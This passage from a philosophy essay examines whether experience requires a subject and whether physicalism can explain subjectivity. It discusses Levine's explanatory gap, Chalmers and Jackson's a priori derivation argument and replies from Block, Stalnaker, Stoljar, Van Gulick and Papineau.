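All these reports raise a problem about memory, because it is hard to see who could remember an experience that nobody had. Coseru argues that an experience without a subject is impossible, because undergoing an experience, and certainly reporting it, presupposes the subject that the person making the report denies.

This is a good objection to the claim that an experience belonged to nobody. Sean took the drug and described the light, so it is natural to say that the experience was his. But the objection doesn't show that he was aware of himself at the time. His brain could have stored information about a white light and nothing about a person seeing it, and he could have added the "I" when he recalled the experience. Similarly, if Ana remembers a view from a hilltop, she can infer that she was standing there, even if she gave no thought to herself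 at the time.

Another difficulty is that failing to remember a self is different from remembering that there was none. Powerful drugs can disturb memory, and Sean may have had a faint sense of himself throughout and forgotten it. If he had noticed at the time that his self was missing, we would not need to rely as much on his memory, but he would then have been thinking about himself, so the state would not have been entirely selfless. Coseru also quotes Philip Sullivan, a psychiatrist who had injured his head in a car accident. Sullivan recalled an awareness with "no I as its subject and no content as its object". He may only later have contrasted it with his awareness before the accident, which had always been *his*.

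Critics of for-me-ness face the same uncertainty. Howell and Thompson say that unreflective moments seem impersonal when we recall them. But a faint sense of self would be easy to forget, so its absence from memory is only weak evidence that it was absent from the experience.

### What the evidence could show about physicalism

If neuroscientists could reliably weaken and restore people's sense of self by changing activity in one part of the brain, that would support a physical explanation of the sense of self, especially if they could also say how the mechanism works. Dualists could accept the finding, because they agree that brain changes affect experience, but they would have to say what the non-physical contributes. The finding would not show whether experience needs a subject, because a person can remain the subject of an experience while losing all sense of being one.

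The evidence could do more to decide between physicalist theories. Billon and Kriegel point out that if even one conscious state lacked for-me-ness, every theory that treats for-me-ness as essential to consciousness would be false, including Rosenthal's and Kriegel's. These two theories are most at risk if the missing feature is awareness of an experience as one's own. A physicalist who did not tie consciousness to self-awareness could accept that Sean's experience of the light came with no sense of self, but would still have to explain why there was anything it was like for Sean to have it.

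## What would count as a physicalist explanation of subjectivity

Critics make much the same complaint about most physicalist theories of the subject, which is that they don't explain why there is anyone for whom the coffee tastes of something. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what an explanation has to achieve. A physicalist could have any of three aims:

1. To show that the physical facts fix the facts about subjectivity, so that no physical duplicate of Ana could lack her experience.
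2. To show that someone who knew all the physical facts could derive the facts about subjectivity from them, without further evidence.
3. To make it intelligible why some physical processes give rise to subjectivity.

Physicalism, as List and Howell define it, requires only that the physical facts determine all the others. A physicalist could therefore be right and still fail at the other two aims. Suppose an infallible oracle told us that tasting coffee is a certain pattern of firing in the brain, and that this identity is necessary, like that of water and H2O. We would then know that physicalism is true of the taste. But we couldn't have worked out the identity from neuroscience, and we still wouldn't understand why that pattern should taste of anything.

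The second and third aims are more similar, but they also differ. A computer might derive a fact about Ana's experience from physics in a billion steps without its human users understanding why the fact holds. McKilliam (2025) says in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* that philosophers of mind usually require only that an ideally rational being could understand an explanation. The computer's derivation might meet that standard.

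### Levine's explanatory gap

*Materialism and Qualia* (Levine 1983) starts from Kripke's argument that pain can't be the firing of C-fibres, because it seems that either could occur without the other. Levine denies that what we can imagine settles what is possible, so he doesn't think the argument refutes physicalism. But he thinks Kripke's contrast between heat and pain shows that we understand heat much better.

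Before anyone knew about molecules, people thought of heat as whatever makes us feel warm, expands the mercury in a thermometer and causes some gases to rise. Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules can play this role, and nothing else about heat needs explaining. Part of our concept of pain is similar. When sharp metal pierces the skin, nerve endings excite the C-fibres, and the person pulls away. If pain were whatever plays this role, the C-fibres would explain it completely. But pain also feels a certain way, and C-fibre firing seems to fit that feeling no better than any other.

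Levine's *On Leaving Out What It's Like* uses boiling water to illustrate a successful explanation. Fast-moving molecules near the surface escape the attraction of their neighbours. As the water gets hotter, the pressure of the escaping molecules rises, and when it equals atmospheric pressure, bubbles form and the water boils. Levine thinks anyone who understood the full explanation would find it inconceivable that H2O would not boil at 212°F at sea level, provided the rest of chemistry stayed the same. By contrast, however detailed an account of the brain becomes, we can still coherently imagine everything it describes happening without there being anything it is like to undergo it.

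On Levine's account, a reduction has two stages. We first work out what causal role our concept of a thing describes, and then discover what plays that role. The method fails for pain because our concept of how pain feels doesn't describe a causal role. Levine admits he has no theory of concepts that would fully support this account. If our concept of water consisted of all our beliefs about what water does, each new discovery would change the concept, and chemists would not have been learning about the same thing all along.

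Physicalists can answer that explanation has to stop somewhere. Physicists don't derive the strength of gravity from anything more basic, and nobody thinks this makes falling bodies mysterious. Levine replies that gravity is a basic feature of the universe, whereas experience seems to occur only in highly organised systems. It would be odd for brute facts to first appear at that level. This is a good reason to look for an explanation, though it doesn't guarantee there is one.

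Levine argues that the gap also leaves us unable to tell whether creatures physically unlike us feel pain, even if there is a physical fact that settles it. Suppose we meet aliens who behave as we do when we are in pain, but whose hydraulic nervous systems have D-valves instead of C-fibres. Pain might be only C-fibre firing, or it might be either C-fibre firing or the opening of D-valves. If we knew what it was about C-fibres that made their firing hurt, we could check whether D-valves had the same feature.

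### When the subject is what needs explaining

Levine's early examples mostly concern qualities. He asks, for instance, why the brain process that occurs when he looks at a ripe apple goes with the look of red and not with the look of a cucumber. In a later remark that McKilliam quotes, he asks instead how a physical object could be a subject of experience, "enjoying, not merely instantiating" its states (a red ball merely instantiates its colour).

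Someone to whom apples looked green would still be a subject, so a theory could narrow the explanatory gap about qualities without narrowing the gap about subjects. For example, a description of how the brain codes colours might explain why orange looks more like red than like blue, but not why colours look like anything to anyone.

The gap about subjects is in one way harder for physicalists to explain. They can say that Mary fails to derive the look of red because she lacks a concept that people acquire by seeing red. But Mary has experiences even in her black-and-white room, so she already has what she needs to form the concept of there being something it is like to have an experience. If she still can't derive from physics that other people are subjects, physicalists have to say that this concept is isolated from her physical concepts, since she isn't missing any experience she needs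 to form it.

Part of what we mean by calling Ana a subject is that she perceives the world from one place, remembers what she has perceived and acts on it. A brain can do these things, so physicalists can apply Levine's two stages to them. If the concept of a subject included nothing more, there would be no explanatory gap. But zombie Ana would do all these things too, so the gap remains for anyone who finds zombies conceivable.

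### Whether reduction requires derivation

Levine's contrast assumes that we could derive facts about water from chemistry. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, defend this assumption using four bodies of truths:

- P contains all the truths of a completed physics.
- Q says what every subject's experience is like at every time.
- T says that the world contains nothing beyond what the other truths require.
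- I tells the reasoner who and when they are, like a "you are here" marker on a map.

They argue that someone who knew all four and could reason perfectly could work out any ordinary truth about things like water or life without further evidence. This person could work out from P how matter behaves at every scale, and from P and Q together how things look and feel. Someone who knew how a liquid behaves, what it consists of, where it is found and how it looks and tastes would know whether it was water.

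Chalmers and Jackson think we can apply the word "water" to a complete description of the world without a definition of water, just as we can apply "knowledge" to a described case. Suppose Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Most philosophers agree that Smith's belief is true and justified but isn't knowledge. They can reach this verdict from the description alone, even though decades of work haven't produced an accepted definition of knowledge.

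They disagree about whether anyone could derive Q from the other three, so they leave that question open. Together they claim that if Q isn't derivable, experience has no reductive explanation of the kind that water has.

Block and Stalnaker (1999), in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, reject this standard. They argue that ordinary scientific reductions don't meet it either, so failing to meet it isn't a special problem for consciousness. Chalmers and Jackson quote several of their arguments. In one, a woman who has never heard of molecules receives a complete physical theory and a microphysical description of boiling water. She can't deduce that the description applies to water, because for all she knows the liquid in her own lakes is something else. In another, a non-physical "ghost heat" exists alongside molecular motion and does everything it does. Physics doesn't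 exclude ghost heat, and scientists ignore it only because they prefer simpler theories.

Chalmers and Jackson have adequate replies to both examples. The woman lacks the information in I, from which she could learn where she is, and T rules out ghost heat.

Block and Stalnaker's better argument is that our judgments about imagined cases depend on theories and methods we have absorbed from science, even when we make those judgments by reflection alone. For example, we may classify liquids as we do partly because we have learned from experience that the world is fairly simple. Chalmers and Jackson reply that we can also apply our concepts to imagined worlds that are not simple. They conclude that our belief in simplicity may have helped to shape our concept of water, but that it isn't what justifies us in applying the concept.

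According to *Reductive explanation, concepts, and a priori entailment* (2011), Chalmers and Jackson's account of this ability depends on a disputed view of what people must be able to do to have a concept such as water. *Blocking the A Priori Passage* objects that the reasoner would need principles linking microphysics to everyday things, and that they can't account for these principles without making their position trivial.

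Another of Chalmers and Jackson's examples shows that the contrast with consciousness doesn't depend on settling this dispute. In it, someone accepts every fact about Samuel Clemens, including that he published *Huckleberry Finn* under the name "Mark Twain", but denies that Mark Twain existed. We would think this person was using the name oddly rather than missing a further fact. But if someone accepts every fact about Ana's brain and denies that coffee tastes of anything to her, the disagreement seems to be about Ana, not about words. This difference remains even if our judgement about Twain relies on some background science.

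### Identities that nobody can derive

Some physicalists accept the difference and say that identities don't need explaining. Once we know that Clemens is Twain, it makes little sense to ask why they are the same person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a physicalist might argue similarly about experience. Scientists find that a brain state and an experience always occur together, conclude that they are the same thing because this is simpler than positing two, and treat further questions as misguided.

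Chalmers and Jackson answer that although nothing has to cause a thing to be itself, people can usually derive an identity from other facts. Someone who knew everything about DNA's role in reproduction could work out that genes are DNA. If nobody could derive the identity of pain with a brain process, it would play the same part in our explanations as a dualist's law connecting the two, because we would infer it from correlations and couldn't explain it. They conclude that such an identity would connect pain to the brain process but leave the explanatory gap open.

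They go further and argue that a regularity in nature that nobody can derive from anything else is a fundamental law, so this sort of physicalism turns into dualism. This is less convincing, because a law connects two things, whereas an identity concerns only one. We learn about laws and identities in the same way, but that doesn't show that an identity involves two things. The physicalist's identity could still be true, in which case the first of the three aims would succeed and the second would fail.

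### Accepting a gap

Physicalists who accept that there is a gap still have to say where it comes from. Harman, in *More on explaining a gap*, traces it to two kinds of understanding. Science provides objective understanding. Subjective understanding, which he links to Wilhelm Dilthey's notion of *Verstehen*, involves knowing which experience of one's own would correspond to another creature's. An objective account can't always provide this knowledge, but Harman sees no obvious implication of that limit for what exists.

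This account fits Ben well. He has no experience that corresponds to the taste of coffee, and learning more chemistry won't give him one. But the account doesn't help explain how Ana's brain comes to be a subject. Clara has the subjective understanding that Ben lacks, yet she can't explain any better than he can why there is anyone for whom the coffee has a taste.

In *The Epistemic Approach to the Problem of Consciousness*, Stoljar attributes the gap to our ignorance of some type of physical fact that is relevant to experience. He uses this to answer the zombie argument, in which we imagine a world that matches ours in "all" physical facts but lacks experience. If "all" includes the unknown facts, we haven't really conceived of such a world. If it includes only the known ones, the argument shows that experience can vary independently of some physical facts, which is compatible with physicalism.

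Stoljar's proposal applies to subjects as readily as to qualities, and it leaves the second aim open, since someone who knew the missing facts might be able to derive Ana's experience from them. Unlike McGinn, who thinks human biology prevents us from ever solving the problem, Stoljar takes no position on whether people will discover these facts. He points out that we could know a fact is permanently beyond us only if we knew where the limits of human knowledge lie and that the fact falls outside them.

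Critics ask why the missing facts should be relevant. Jerry Fodor suggested that the mind depends on the large-scale structure of matter rather than its ultimate nature, and David Lewis held that physicists already understand ordinary matter under mild conditions very well. Stoljar replies that scientists may understand the brain's mass and shape, but they clearly don't understand how consciousness depends on it. He is right, but this doesn't show that a missing physical fact is the reason, since type-B physicalists and dualists explain the same failure differently.

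It is also hard to see what kind of fact would help. If it were another fact about how parts of the brain are arranged or what they do, we could presumably imagine it holding without experience, as we can with the facts we know. A quite different kind of fact might not count as physical. Stoljar grants that it is surprisingly difficult to say what physicalism requires. His proposal is a good reason not to treat the zombie argument as decisive, but it doesn't yet explain anything about subjects.

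Van Gulick thinks his own theory predicts an explanatory gap. He accepts that the theory is incomplete as an explanation, since outsiders can't understand some facts about experience. But he considers it complete at a higher level, "because it explains why such limits must exist". Similarly, a theory of the eye can explain why people have a blind spot without showing them what they are missing.

This is a reasonable standard for epistemic subjectivity. A theory of taste can't be expected to make Ben taste coffee, so it would be enough for the theory to explain why it can't. Van Gulick's argument for the limit has weaknesses, but a better argument could replace it. The standard is less suitable for experiential subjectivity. On his theory, creatures with different minds can't fully understand one another's experiences, but this doesn't explain why people, who are subjects themselves, can't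 see how a brain produces a subject. Explaining that failure wouldn't be enough to support physicalism either, because a dualist can also explain why explanation stops, by saying that the laws connecting brains with experience are fundamental.

### Whether a feeling of mystery is evidence

Even a correct theory might leave consciousness feeling mysterious. McKilliam describes a friend's four-year-old daughter who asks why snowflakes have six sides. The right answer, which involves the shape of the water molecule, doesn't help her understand, but a story about elves who make snowflakes and love the number six might satisfy her completely. Adults also accept false explanations. The philosopher J. D. Trout points out that people once confidently explained mental illness by demonic possession. Others reply that a sense of understanding has often guided scientists well, but they agree that an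 explanation can succeed without it.

Papineau (2011) gives a reason to be especially suspicious of the feeling in this case. He thinks the impression of an explanatory gap comes entirely from an intuitive conviction that dualism is true, which can persist despite contrary evidence. If so, we might feel just as puzzled by a complete and correct physicalist theory as by a bad one, and our puzzlement would be very weak evidence that the theory had left something out.

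But the failure to derive facts about experience from physical facts is not a feeling. Many philosophers of science think a theory explains something if it lets researchers predict and control it. By that standard, there may be no deep barrier to explaining consciousness. McKilliam argues that adopting this standard avoids the philosophers' problem without solving it. Elsewhere in science, facts about larger things seem to follow from facts about the underlying mechanisms, even if scientists rarely spell out the derivation. But facts about experience don't seem to follow from facts about the brain.

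The child's puzzlement should disappear when she learns some chemistry. Philosophers who know a lot of neuroscience are still puzzled by consciousness, which is some evidence that their puzzlement isn't simply due to a lack of education. This doesn't show whether the problem lies in our theories, our concepts or the world.

Consciousness is also harder to predict and control than most things, because researchers disagree about how to detect it when nobody can report it. The global workspace theory fits people who can say what they saw but is less helpful with a garden snail. Information travels widely through a snail's nervous system, and we can't tell from the theory whether this amounts to a workspace. The same difficulty arises with Levine's aliens, since we don't know which feature of our own brains to look for in theirs.

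Some researchers hope to study consciousness as scientists studied temperature. People first judged heat by touch, noticed that fluids expand when things feel hotter, and built thermometers that could eventually correct their sense of touch. In people, conscious perception seems to go with certain abilities, such as overriding an automatic response and quickly noticing that a learned pattern no longer holds. McKilliam thinks that if fish had these abilities and lost them under the same conditions as people do, this would be compelling evidence that fish process information in the way that gives rise to experience in us. It would then be plausible that there is something it is like to be a fish. However, several groups of abilities might overlap, and researchers could disagree about which one matters.
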